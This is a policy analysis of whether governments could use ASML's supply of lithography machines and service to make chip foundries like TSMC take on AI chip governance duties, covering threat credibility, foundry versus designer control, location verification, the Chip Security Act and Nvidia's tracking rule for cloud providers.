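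BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep running but didn't intend to license equipment that would expand them or upgrade their technology. This set a clear condition on what the companies could do, with a deadline four months away. It wasn't a punishment, since BIS didn't accuse the companies of breaking their commitments.

The factories never lost their supply. Just before the deadline, SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that the two memory makers had approval for 2026 and would have to reapply each year. TSMC said it had received an annual licence for Nanjing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Issues 2026 Chip-Tool Licenses for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC*. BIS now reviews a plan for the coming year, which the companies find less burdensome than applying separately for every shipment.

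The annual licences are the closest of these cases to the ASML lever. A government with power over ASML's exports could likewise approve parts for TSMC one year at a time and review TSMC's conduct before each new approval. The licences show that large chipmakers will accept such an arrangement, at least for factories that make up a minor part of their business, as Nanjing does for TSMC. An annual review of TSMC's main fabs in Taiwan would alarm the company, its customers and the Taiwanese government far more.

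The condition on expansion is also unusually easy to enforce. A chipmaker can't add much capacity without buying more machines, and BIS is refusing to license them. If Samsung tried to expand anyway, BIS would see it in the equipment requests and could refuse them without any further threat. A duty to report chips or vet customers isn't tied to equipment purchases in this way. TSMC could neglect that duty without changing how it uses its scanners, so licensing officials would need another way to find out.

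### Pressure without an ASML threat

In the Huawei and Sophgo cases, American equipment mattered mainly because it gave the United States legal authority over the chips. TSMC had to obey because shipping them would have been an offence. Losing access to tools was one of several risks it faced, and it is impossible to say how much that risk affected its decision compared with fines, its American customers and its relations with Washington. If the Dutch government threatened TSMC through ASML, TSMC would not face some of those other pressures, and its American customers would probably side with it.

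The demands also mostly required foundries to refuse work. TSMC's management could drop Huawei with a single instruction to stop work. The quarterly reports take more effort, but they use information that foundries already have or can request from a customer. None of the cases required a foundry to change how a chip works. For example, BIS never asked TSMC to add location verification to Nvidia's processors, and TSMC's compliance over Huawei is not evidence that it could do so.

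More pressure can still change how a foundry handles uncertainty. After Sophgo, TSMC had reason to turn away doubtful Chinese orders, and by November 2026 it was checking shareholders and shipping routes it might once have ignored. Its ASML supply is worth far more to it than a billion dollars, so a threat to that supply might have made it this careful years earlier. That could have stopped or shrunk the Sophgo order, but it would also have made TSMC turn away more orders from honest customers. A better disguised buyer, using a designer in an allied country with no visible Chinese owner, might still have passed every check.

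## Whether a threat to withhold supply would be believed, and when it would be needed

A government that stopped ASML from servicing TSMC's scanners would hurt TSMC badly, but it would also cut off chips that its own companies are waiting for. TSMC knows this and might reasonably expect the government to back down. Milder threats are easier to believe. ASML can't meet demand in 2027 or 2028, so a government could redirect TSMC's next scanners to other chipmakers with fairly little harm to itself. In most cases where that would work, though, a direct order to the foundry or the chip designer would work too.

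### Threats and chokepoints

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling points out that people who make threats usually don't want to carry them out. Doing so would hurt both sides, so the other side has reason to think the threat is a bluff.

Schelling describes several ways to make such a threat believable. A government can give up its freedom to back down, for instance by passing a law that makes the punishment automatic. It can split a large threat into small steps and carry out the first to show that it would carry out the rest. Or it can start something that might get out of hand, so that the other side fears an outcome nobody would choose deliberately.

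In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguishes deterring someone from acting from making someone act, which he calls compellence. Compellence needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can keep delaying. It also needs an assurance that the pressure will stop once the other side complies. That assurance would be hard to give TSMC, because governments want to use ASML for so many purposes. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024) reports that the largest EU countries hoped to use it as leverage to protect their car industries from American subsidies. If TSMC agreed to report its chips, it might wonder whether a demand on another subject would follow.

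*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains where this kind of power comes from. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use it, can watch what passes through or cut others off. The paper calls cutting others off the chokepoint effect. One of its main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

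ASML is clearly a chokepoint in this sense, but cutting TSMC off from it would be more like disconnecting the banks of New York than those of Iran. Most of the world's banks could manage without Iran's, but hardly anyone who buys advanced chips could do without TSMC. Van der Lugt calls ASML and TSMC the chip industry's two chokepoints.

### How much ASML and TSMC need each other

In 2025 ASML made 23.9 percent of its sales (€7.8 billion) to a single customer, up from 16.6 percent a year earlier. ASML doesn't name the customer, but it is almost certainly TSMC, since all of Taiwan accounted for 25.5 percent of sales. In an ordinary year, losing that customer would severely hurt ASML.

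If TSMC cancelled an order now, ASML could probably sell the machine to someone else, because other customers are buying unusually heavily this year. ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026. At the end of 2025 it had unfilled orders worth €38.8 billion, of which 40 percent came from memory makers, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. In the first quarter of 2026, South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, provided 45 percent of ASML's revenue, Heise reported.

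TSMC has tested its bargaining power over High-NA, ASML's newest kind of EUV scanner. High-NA scanners have a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, which reduces the smallest feature they can print from about 13 nanometres to 8. Each costs around €350 million. TSMC publicly complained about the price, and in April 2026 it said it would keep using standard EUV scanners until at least 2029.

Nilesh Jasani, who runs an investment firm, argues in Asia Times that TSMC can wait to adopt High-NA machines because no other company can use so many of ASML's machines so well. He also thinks TSMC's leverage over ASML may have peaked, because Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix are all buying High-NA. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that Intel has already used High-NA on a high-volume processor, and predicts that TSMC will let others deal with the early problems.

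TSMC's decision to turn down High-NA EUV is weak evidence that it could resist a government. It rejected the more expensive machine because its cheaper standard EUV machines worked, and ASML makes those too. Staying with standard EUV makes TSMC more dependent on ASML's upgrades to get more output from those machines. A threat to withhold High-NA would be pointless for now, since TSMC doesn't plan to use it before the end of the decade.

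TSMC is protected mainly by how much others depend on its chips. It makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, including Nvidia's AI processors and Apple's phone chips. If all its EUV scanners stopped at once, most of that supply would stop too. American cloud companies would lose the processors they have planned their data centres around, and European governments would have trouble buying servers and phones for their offices.

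Nobody could replace TSMC quickly. Jasani puts its leading-edge output at more than 150,000 wafers a month. Rapidus, a Japanese company backed by its government, plans to start mass production in 2027 with 6,000 a month, less than 4 percent of TSMC's output. Samsung and Intel are much further along than Rapidus, but a chip designed for TSMC's process needs extensive redesign before another foundry can make it.

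### When a foundry would give in

Leaving aside pride and politics, a foundry should accept a duty when:

cost of the duty < chance that the government carries out the threat × the foundry's loss if it does

The government has its own calculation. It should carry out the threat only when:

government's loss < what it gains by carrying out the threat

If a foundry has already refused, the government gains from withholding supply by changing that foundry's mind and by making other foundries take the next threat seriously. A foundry that can estimate what the government would gain and lose by withholding supply will use those estimates to judge how likely the threat is to be carried out when deciding whether to comply.

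The following example covers two years and uses round numbers. TSMC doesn't publish how many scanners it has or what each one earns, so these are assumptions:

- TSMC has 150 EUV scanners. Chips printed on them bring in $100 billion a year, and losing those sales would cost it $60 billion in profit. One scanner-year is therefore worth about $670 million in sales and $400 million in profit.
- Each dollar of missing TSMC chips costs the economy of the country making the threat two dollars, because designers and cloud companies earn more from a chip than TSMC does.
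- Reporting AI chips to a registry costs TSMC $40 million over the two years. Refusing to make AI chips without location verification costs it $2 billion in lost orders.

The four threats also need some assumptions:

- *A later place in the queue.* Forty scanners each arrive six months late. TSMC's share of ASML's sales, applied to the roughly 85 scanners planned for 2027, gives about 20 a year. Other chipmakers receive the machines instead and make up nine-tenths of the lost output.
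- *A withheld upgrade.* Half of TSMC's scanners stay at 220 wafers an hour instead of going up to 230, the speed that ASML (2025) now reports for its newest standard EUV model.
- *Slower parts.* Repairs take longer, and TSMC's EUV output falls by 5 percent.
- *A full service stop.* Output over the two years is 18 percent lower, as in the starting case of the earlier example about spare parts. New scanners still arrive.

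| Threat | Scanner-years TSMC loses | TSMC's loss | Government's loss | Chance needed for the registry | Chance needed for location verification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Later place in the queue | 20 | $8.0bn | $2.7bn | 0.5% | 25% |
| Withheld upgrade | 6.8 | $2.7bn | $9.1bn | 1.5% | 73% |
| Slower parts | 15 | $6.0bn | $20bn | 0.7% | 33% |
| Full service stop | 54 | $21.6bn | $72bn | 0.2% | 9% |

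The registry would cost TSMC so little that almost any threat would be enough to make it agree. TSMC should accept if it sees even a 1-in-200 chance that refusing would move it back in the queue for ASML's machines. But it might well agree just because a government asked, so its agreement would be weak evidence that it believed the threat.

Whether TSMC believes the threat matters much more when the demand is location verification. TSMC would need to see only a 9 percent chance of a full service stop to comply, the lowest figure for any of the threats, but a full stop would also cost the government the most. If making an example of TSMC were worth $5 billion to the government, it would carry out only the threat about the queue. Even if the example were worth $50 billion, a full stop would cost the government more than it gained.

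The two columns of losses show that the government loses more than three dollars for every dollar TSMC loses from a withheld upgrade, slower parts or a full stop, but about a third of a dollar from a later place in the queue. The exact ratios depend on the assumptions, but under any of them the losses differ because a scanner that goes to another company still prints chips, while one waiting for a part does not.

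The estimate that other companies would make up nine-tenths of the lost output may be too high. Samsung and Intel couldn't immediately make Nvidia's TSMC designs, and memory makers would use the extra scanners for a different product, though one that AI servers also need. If the other companies made up only half the lost output, the government's loss would rise to about $13 billion, still far less than the cost of a full stop but more than TSMC would lose.

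The model treats the threatening country as the main customer for the chips, which describes the United States better than the Netherlands. If the Dutch government carried out a threat, it would lose fewer chips than the United States would but more of ASML's business, and it would anger the US government. A foundry judging a Dutch threat would probably care more about how long the Dutch government could withstand American pressure than about how many chips the Netherlands buys.

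### Which threats are believable now

ASML's order book makes a threat to move a foundry back in the queue more useful than it would have been a few years ago. The company plans to supply 65 EUV scanners in 2026 and 30 percent more in 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026). It had been aiming for 110 a year by 2028 and is now considering perhaps a dozen more, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters report from October. ASML says even the planned expansion won't meet demand.

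A chipmaker that loses its place in ASML's delivery queue can't simply pay for the next available machine, and it might have to leave much of a new fab idle. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion in 2026. Twenty EUV scanners at $200 million each would cost about $4 billion of that, but the other equipment can't finish a leading-edge chip without them. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) makes the general point that a delay at one stage can reduce the return on a much larger investment.

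Withholding machines due in 2027 and 2028 would mean going back on orders ASML has already accepted. Customers have made down payments that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, described as "enough to hurt" if they cancel. ASML would have to return TSMC's money or argue that a government order excused the delay, and its other customers would wonder whether their own places in the queue were safe.

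Customers want to order machines for 2029 and 2030, but ASML is holding off while it assesses its capacity and their readiness. A government could therefore announce conditions for those machines before anyone had a contract. The threat would be easier for ASML to administer and for TSMC to believe, since the government would only have to withhold something it hadn't yet approved. However, the punishment would arrive three or four years later. A company that plans fabs years ahead would still take it seriously, but an official worried about this year's AI chips might find it of little use.

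TSMC said in July that it didn't expect equipment supply to limit its expansion. It may have already secured the scanners it needs, in which case it could lose a good place in the queue. Or it may have some slack, and so would suffer less from a delay than the example assumes.

The queue for scanners could also disappear. Nordqvist notes that customers may express interest in a future order without buying, and that their forecasts can change before delivery. Some investors already doubt that spending on AI will pay off. If demand fell, TSMC would have less to fear from a late scanner, and ASML would have more trouble finding another buyer. ASML's most believable threat would then be much weaker, and it would depend more on its largest customer.

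#### Withholding an upgrade

Withholding an upgrade would follow Schelling's advice to begin with a small step. According to Jasani, the increase from 220 to 230 wafers an hour comes as a software key, which ASML sells as part of a productivity package. A government could withhold the key for a few scanners to show that it was serious, then release it as soon as TSMC complied. The government should have a firmer legal basis for withholding an upgrade than for withholding a repair, because the EU's exemption covers only the minimum software needed to run or maintain a machine.

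Withholding an upgrade from TSMC during a shortage would reduce the world's output of chips, and no other chipmaker could use the key for TSMC's machine. Withholding upgrades would work best as a brief warning. If the withholding lasted for years, the government would be giving up a good deal to cause TSMC a fairly small loss.

#### Slowing down parts

Slower deliveries of parts would be harder to recognise as punishment, because ASML and its suppliers also have ordinary shortages. A government could deny that a delay was deliberate, which might help it avoid a diplomatic row but would weaken the threat. TSMC can't respond to a demand if it thinks the parts are merely late, so the government would have to tell it, at least privately, that the delay was linked to the demand.

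The effect of withholding supply would also be hard to control. TSMC's stock of spare parts would hide it at first, but then an unlucky series of failures could stop far more scanners than the government intended. Schelling thought this kind of risk could make a threat more frightening, but it could also frighten the government making the threat, particularly if the lost chips were meant for its own AI companies.

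#### Stopping all service

A threat to stop all service to TSMC would be hard to believe in peacetime. Based on the earlier figures, a stop would remove about 16 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips over two years (18 percent of TSMC's 90 percent share), and the shortage would still be getting worse at the end. Nvidia, Apple and the cloud companies would press Washington to end it within weeks. TSMC would have several months of spare parts and could expect its customers to do much of its lobbying.

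An invasion of Taiwan would be different, because the government would then want the machines to stop.

A government could make a threat to stop supply more believable by making TSMC's licence for parts expire every year. Officials could then end supply by not renewing it, much as the Dutch government did when ASML's licence for EUV exports to China ran out in 2019. TSMC would have the last chance to avoid the damage. But everyone would know that the government could still renew the licence the next morning.

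A foundry has good reason to believe a threatened fine, because a government can collect it without reducing the supply of chips. But fines are small compared with the value of ASML's support. In the example, a 50 percent chance of a $1 billion fine has the same expected cost to TSMC as a 2.3 percent chance of a full service stop. If TSMC thinks the chance of a stop is below 2.3 percent, the fine is the stronger threat.

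### Whether a direct order would be enough

Even a believable threat is unnecessary if the government can tell the foundry what to do. How much leverage ASML adds depends mostly on where the foundry is and whether the foundry's government would help.

The US government would have little reason to withhold ASML's parts from fabs in the United States, because it can regulate them directly. Congress could require Intel's American fabs and TSMC's fabs in Arizona to report every AI chip they make, and enforce this with inspections, fines and criminal penalties. If it wanted chips to have a security feature, it could require Nvidia or AMD, which decide what goes into the design, to include one. Withholding parts would add a punishment that also hurt American chip production.

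If a court blocked the order because it thought the government had no authority to impose the duty, it would probably also object to the government imposing it by threatening to withhold Intel's spare parts. A clearer law would be a better remedy than a backup threat.

Washington has other ways to influence a foundry in an allied country, such as TSMC. US export controls already cover many of the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan, and TSMC has usually complied without any threat to its supply from ASML. Washington can also give orders to the American companies that design most AI chips, or ask Taiwan to impose the requirement itself.

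A request to an ally can come with a lot of pressure. According to van der Lugt, when Washington wanted the Dutch government to limit DUV exports to China, it even brought American support for Ukraine into the talks. A government with that many ways to influence an ally doesn't need to put the ally's chip industry at risk.

ASML would add much more leverage for the Netherlands or the EU, which have no other strong hold on TSMC. A European government that wanted a chip registry could use its approval of the 2029 and 2030 scanners to get the Taiwanese and US governments to consider the proposal. But if both refused, Europe would have to delay scanners that its own industries also depend on. Europe might therefore be able to use ASML to join the negotiations, but not to decide their outcome.

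The objection is weakest when a foundry with EUV machines is in an unwilling country. Suppose a country leaves an agreement on AI chips and tells its foundry to stop reporting. If local companies design the chips, there is no American designer to give orders to, and the foundry may ignore American law. But the foundry would still need a replacement when a droplet generator broke, and ASML's refusal to send one would work without help from the country's courts or police.

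The foundry's government could still forbid it to give in. The threat would then have to persuade the government, which might accept a loss that a company wouldn't. Other suppliers, including the American makers of etching and inspection equipment, could also stop work, in which case ASML would be one part of a wider embargo, though the hardest to replace.

A threat to withhold supply would be more credible against a small foundry than against TSMC. If a foundry made 5 percent of the world's leading-edge chips, a two-year service stop like the one in the example would remove less than 1 percent of world supply. Other countries could tolerate that loss, so the foundry would have reason to believe the threat.

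No country with a large EUV fab fits this description today, but new owners are likely. Jasani mentions chipmaking plans in Saudi Arabia and India, though most announced projects will probably never need EUV. When a country buys its first scanners, a government could set the buyer's duties before approving the sale. Refusing the sale would take no existing chips off the market, and the buyer would have no earlier scanners to fall back on. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put conditions on supply in this way, although they would apply to states. A condition at the first sale would also give both sides a written understanding of what could later cause the buyer to lose service.

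SMIC is a foundry in a hostile country and has never had EUV machines, so it has no EUV support to lose. It still relies on ASML's DUV scanners, so in theory a government could offer to keep those running if SMIC reported its AI chips. A direct order to SMIC or Huawei wouldn't have much effect, so in this case ASML would give a government leverage it otherwise lacks.

But current American policy leaves little room for that bargain. The MATCH Act would restrict servicing at SMIC whatever SMIC did about reporting, and its supporters want to reduce China's production of advanced chips. A threat to cut off service can't change SMIC's behaviour if SMIC expects to lose the service anyway. Washington would have to promise continued service in return for compliance, which would mean helping to maintain the fabs it is trying to hold back.

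## What a foundry can and cannot settle about a finished chip

If TSMC accepted a chip governance duty, it could control which designs it printed and for whom, and count what it made. It would have little control over a chip's firmware and none over who eventually owned the chip, where they kept it or what they ran on it. Most of the rules governments want for AI chips concern those later matters. A leading-edge wafer spends roughly three or four months in a fab, but the processors cut from it may run for five years or more in data centres the foundry never deals with.

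### Who controls each property of a chip

The designer draws the circuit layout, and the foundry makes it permanent, since nobody can add a circuit to a finished die. The layout includes the boot ROM, a small amount of permanent code that runs first when the chip powers up and can reject any firmware that lacks the designer's digital signature.

During testing, equipment burns tiny one-time fuses on the die. These can switch off faulty cores, record a serial number or lock debugging connections that an attacker might use. A single burnt fuse can also permanently disable a feature that the foundry made correctly. At this stage the chip may also receive or generate a private key, a secret number that lets it prove its identity. The designer usually decides what the tests do, and the foundry or a separate test company runs them.

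The memory added during packaging largely determines how well the chip can run big AI models. The designer supplies the firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware, and can replace it years after the sale.

| Property | Stage | Who decides | Foundry's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit layout | Printing | Designer | Fixes it in silicon |
| Fuses and keys | Testing | Designer, with whoever runs the tests | Shared |
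| Package and memory | Packaging | Designer, with the packaging company and memory maker | Shared |
| Firmware | Before sale and at every update | Designer | None, comes later |
| Buyer | Sale and every resale | Designer, server makers, later owners | None, comes later |
| Location | Installation and every move | Owner | None, comes later |
| Use | Throughout the chip's life | Operator and its customers | None, comes later |

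### Five duties a foundry could accept

#### Checking customers

The foundry would have to check the designer's owners and the companies that will package and buy the chips, as well as the designer itself. TSMC already does much of this under the January 2025 foundry rule, but it relies on the designer to answer honestly about companies TSMC doesn't deal with. The Sophgo case showed how a foundry can end up supplying Huawei through another customer. Even an honest designer can't know who will own its chips after they have been resold twice.

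#### Refusing unapproved designs

A regulator could approve a design and compute a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single shape. The foundry would compute the same code from the file it received and print the chip only if the two codes matched. The designer would have to submit the design, and each later revision, to the regulator before the foundry could print it.

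Matching the codes is easy, but deciding which designs to approve is much harder. Scher and colleagues point out that a chip's function and capabilities are difficult to tell from its outward characteristics, and their draft treaty leaves the definition of covered hardware to an annex. The draft would stop AI chip production at any facility that inspectors couldn't monitor. A foundry that followed the approved list exactly would still have no influence over where the approved chips went.

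#### Counting and reporting output

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that fabs report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international registry. Inspectors would make surprise visits and compare the reports with fab logs, customs documents and purchases by large cloud companies.

A foundry knows how many wafers it has processed, but the number of finished processors also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose it processes 10,000 wafers with 64 large dies on each, and every processor uses two dies. If 60 percent of the 640,000 dies work, they are enough for 192,000 processors. A yield of 55 percent would be enough for only 176,000. A designer that tests its own dies could therefore hide 16,000 processors by reporting a yield of 55 percent when the true figure was 60.

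The foundry could close that gap if it also did the testing and packaging, as TSMC often does. Otherwise it would need records from the designer or its contractors. An accurate count of the chips would be useful for checking other people's figures, but it wouldn't show where the chips are.

#### Giving each chip an identity

The simplest way to identify a chip is with a serial number stored in its fuses. Software can read the number, but someone can copy it and make another chip appear to have it. A private key is better because the chip can use it to answer a challenge without revealing the key. The designer has to provide the circuits that protect the key and the firmware that uses it.

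Anyone who extracts a chip's key can impersonate the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the main security issue for location checks. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a processor by physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified processors with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. The system's operator would need each chip measured before it left the factory or its first owner. A foundry or test company could take these measurements.

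#### Making only designs with a governance feature

The foundry would have to find the required block of circuitry in the layout, so the designer would have to include it and show the foundry where it was.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists three conditions for relying on a chip's security features: they must be present, unusually secure and used in particular ways. A foundry has a lot of influence over whether a feature is present. It can help with security by printing the design accurately and protecting keys during testing, but it can't make up for a weak design. It can't control how people use the feature.

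### A location block that nobody switches on

A location check needs more than a circuit:

1. The chip stores a private key in protected circuitry.
2. During testing, someone records the matching public key in a registry.
3. Once the chip is in a data centre, its firmware receives a challenge from a "landmark" server at a known place and sends back a signed answer.
4. The server times the answer and works out the greatest distance the chip could be from it.
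5. Someone compares the result with the chip's registered location and investigates if they don't match.

Adding a delay only makes a chip look farther away, so a smuggler can't use one to make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia. A stolen key is more dangerous, because a small device near the landmark server could use it to answer in place of a chip somewhere else.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. That accuracy, which corresponds to a round trip of about 0.2 milliseconds, is usually enough to tell countries apart but not to identify one data centre in a crowded city.

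Now suppose a foundry prints the location block exactly as drawn and the keys are in order, but the designer's firmware never switches the block on. The chips work normally and ignore every location challenge. Who has broken a rule depends on how the government wrote it:

| Rule | Foundry | Designer |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry may print only designs that contain the block | Complied | Had no duty |
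| The foundry must also get the designer's written promise to switch it on | Complied | Broke its contract with the foundry |
| The foundry must guarantee that finished chips answer location checks | In breach | Had no duty to the government |
| The designer may sell only chips that answer location checks | Had no duty | In breach |

Under the first rule, nobody has done anything wrong and the government still can't locate the chips. If the government cut off TSMC's parts anyway, it would punish the one company that did what it asked, and other foundries would see that complying hadn't protected TSMC.

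If a designer broke a written promise, TSMC would have grounds to refuse its next order. That might be enough to discipline a small designer, but TSMC would be reluctant to enforce the promise against Nvidia, which provides a large part of its business. Making TSMC guarantee the finished chip would give it a stronger reason to act. TSMC could buy some of the chips and test them, but the designer could switch the feature off in an update a week later. To protect itself, TSMC would need some control over Nvidia's firmware, and Nvidia would almost certainly object. Putting the duty on Nvidia would be simpler, and a government could do that without involving ASML.

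#### Making the feature harder to disable

A designer could write the boot ROM so that the chip wouldn't start unless the location feature was on. This would move the decision from the firmware to the layout, which the foundry does fix. However, someone would have to confirm that the code worked and that the block, one part of a chip with tens of billions of transistors, was properly connected. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the technological readiness of fab inspections as medium. It gives a low rating to checking that new chips have governance features built to specification, meaning that no working prototypes exist.

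*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee" processor, which could monitor the chip and enforce rules on its use. The rules would be in firmware, and the power to change them could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. A foundry could make all the silicon for such a system correctly and still have no say in the rules.

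### What could go wrong if every foundry obeyed

Suppose every foundry in the world, including those in China, performed all five duties perfectly. Several problems would remain:

- Buyers could resell or smuggle chips. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Nvidia is an approved designer, so no check on TSMC's direct customers would have stopped this.
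- A prohibited user could rent chips in another country. The chips would pass every location check because they never moved. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a related objection, that a chip's location means something only in context.
- The firmware could have a flaw that let an owner turn off the feature or fake its answers.
- Someone could extract a key from a chip, or steal a copy from a company that kept one.
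- Owners would still have all the chips made before the duties began.

The US government recently tried to address renting by regulating data centres. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the BIS rule that tightened foundries' checks in November also requires a licence for overseas data centres that supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. By the usual US measure, that is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027. A foundry couldn't enforce this rule because it cannot know who is renting its chips.

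#### Chips already sold

Older chips would matter less over time if production kept growing quickly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cites a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips made before a duty began would provide about 32 percent of the total after one year, 10 percent after two and 3 percent after three, even if none of them wore out.

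But the same growth makes delay a bigger problem. If foundries needed two more years before they could start including a feature, there would by then be ten times as much computing power without it. For on-chip features more ambitious than simple location checks, Ansari reports an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. Even as the older chips' share of computing power falls, they could still do as much dangerous work as before.

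Designers can often add governance functions to these chips through software. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, finds that location checks based on response times could work through software alone, and urges chip designers to experiment with them. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for its calculations, memory use and power consumption, which designers could adapt for governance. In both cases the hardware is mostly ready, and the remaining work is in firmware, security and administration, which a duty on foundries would do little to speed up.

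### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to placing a duty of this kind on the companies that design and sell AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It would require advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" when they are exported.

The name suggests a circuit, but the definition is much broader. The first version in the U.S. Congress covered any security mechanism that was physical or used software, firmware or hardware. A newer text, which Representative Bill Huizenga submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill, adds examples:

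- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements from a reliable company, usually American, that all the chips are accounted for (the company must keep secure control of them, including during repair and disposal)
- location checks using landmark servers and secure software or firmware
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

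An exporter could therefore satisfy the act with inspectors and a list, if the department allowed it. In the earlier example, where the firmware never switches on the location block, the designer might not have violated the act.

The requirement covers data-centre AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. A chip already abroad could come under it when it changed hands, but an owner who kept the chip wouldn't have to do anything. The act doesn't cover chips that stay inside the United States.

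Huizenga's text says the act doesn't direct the Commerce Department to apply the security requirements to a company that fabricates covered chips unless it also designs them. TSMC would have no duty to secure Nvidia's chips, while Intel could have to secure AI chips that it both designs and makes. The text also doesn't direct the department to require kill switches or hardware changes for location checks. But it lets the department record each chip's location and user, and demand the necessary information from manufacturers as well as designers and sellers. TSMC could therefore have to supply production data.

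#### How soon it would work

The security requirement would take effect within a year of the act becoming law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the original deadline was 180 days. The department would have up to two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so if the act became law in December 2026, those mechanisms might not be mandatory until December 2030.

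Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also criticises the reference to "periodic" audits. Data centre operators who know when inspectors are coming can bring back missing chips or hide prohibited ones, so at least some visits should be at short notice. That seems right, and the department could fix it without another law. The March committee version that Rehman read would have required companies to tell the department when a mechanism failed to confirm that nobody had diverted a chip. Under the June text, the department's rules "may include" such a duty but don't have to. That weakens the system, because such reports would give the department leads.

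People disagree about whether location checks are ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia didn't confirm his account, though its latest announcement makes it easier to believe.

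CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September, concludes that location checks could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would produce leads for investigators. It adds that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. It favours a central system that pings chips automatically, and physical inspections when results are suspicious.

In early December 2026, the act was being added to the annual defence bill but wasn't yet law. Faisal says the agreed measure requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The final text could still change who has to do the tracking or monitoring.

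### Nvidia's rule for cloud companies

On 30 November, without waiting for the law, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold.

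EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says Nvidia's tracking system estimates location from data that servers report about themselves and from communication delays. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia didn't give a start date for the new requirement.

Nvidia can impose this because neoclouds need its chips. Faisal relays a report from The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for customer lists before allocating processors, and can take processors back if a data centre is late. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin the company would gladly adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval.

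Nvidia can withhold the next shipment from a suspicious cloud company and sell it to another one. This is the same kind of pressure as ASML's leverage over foundries, but it applies much closer to the chips a government wants to trace. ASML can pressure that cloud company only by threatening TSMC, which doesn't know the company and has no contract with it.

Nvidia's rule doesn't cover every kind of buyer, and a smuggler won't keep the software running. A processor that stops reporting could still give investigators a lead if someone follows it up. Nvidia also has a commercial reason not to look too hard for problems among its customers. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks to avoid such conflicts. It also recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner.

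### The case for involving foundries

The main argument for putting duties on foundries is that there are so few of them. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all leading-edge chips, apart from those China makes without EUV. A start-up can design an AI processor and send the files to TSMC, but it would need tens of billions of dollars and many years to build a comparable fab. Even as more companies design AI chips, there will probably still be few foundries.

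For now, though, there are also few designers that matter, and most are American companies that the US government can regulate directly. They control the firmware, know their immediate buyers, and can update many chips already in use. A rule for Nvidia would achieve far more for location checks than one for TSMC.

Foundries are more useful for finding designers that a regulator has missed. A new company with a good cover story may be unknown to officials, but it still has to order wafers. A foundry's count also gives the regulator a figure that doesn't come from the designer. If Nvidia reported 176,000 processors and TSMC's production and packaging records pointed to 192,000, officials would know to ask about the other 16,000, which might turn out to be ordinary losses.

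A foundry can also stop production once someone else has found a breach. Suppose a designer in a country that won't cooperate turns off location checks in its firmware. Foreign regulators may be unable to fine the designer, but they could tell TSMC to refuse its next order. TSMC wouldn't have to inspect the firmware or guarantee how the chips behaved, and it has already dropped one customer, Huawei, quickly. The designer would keep its existing chips but have trouble getting more.

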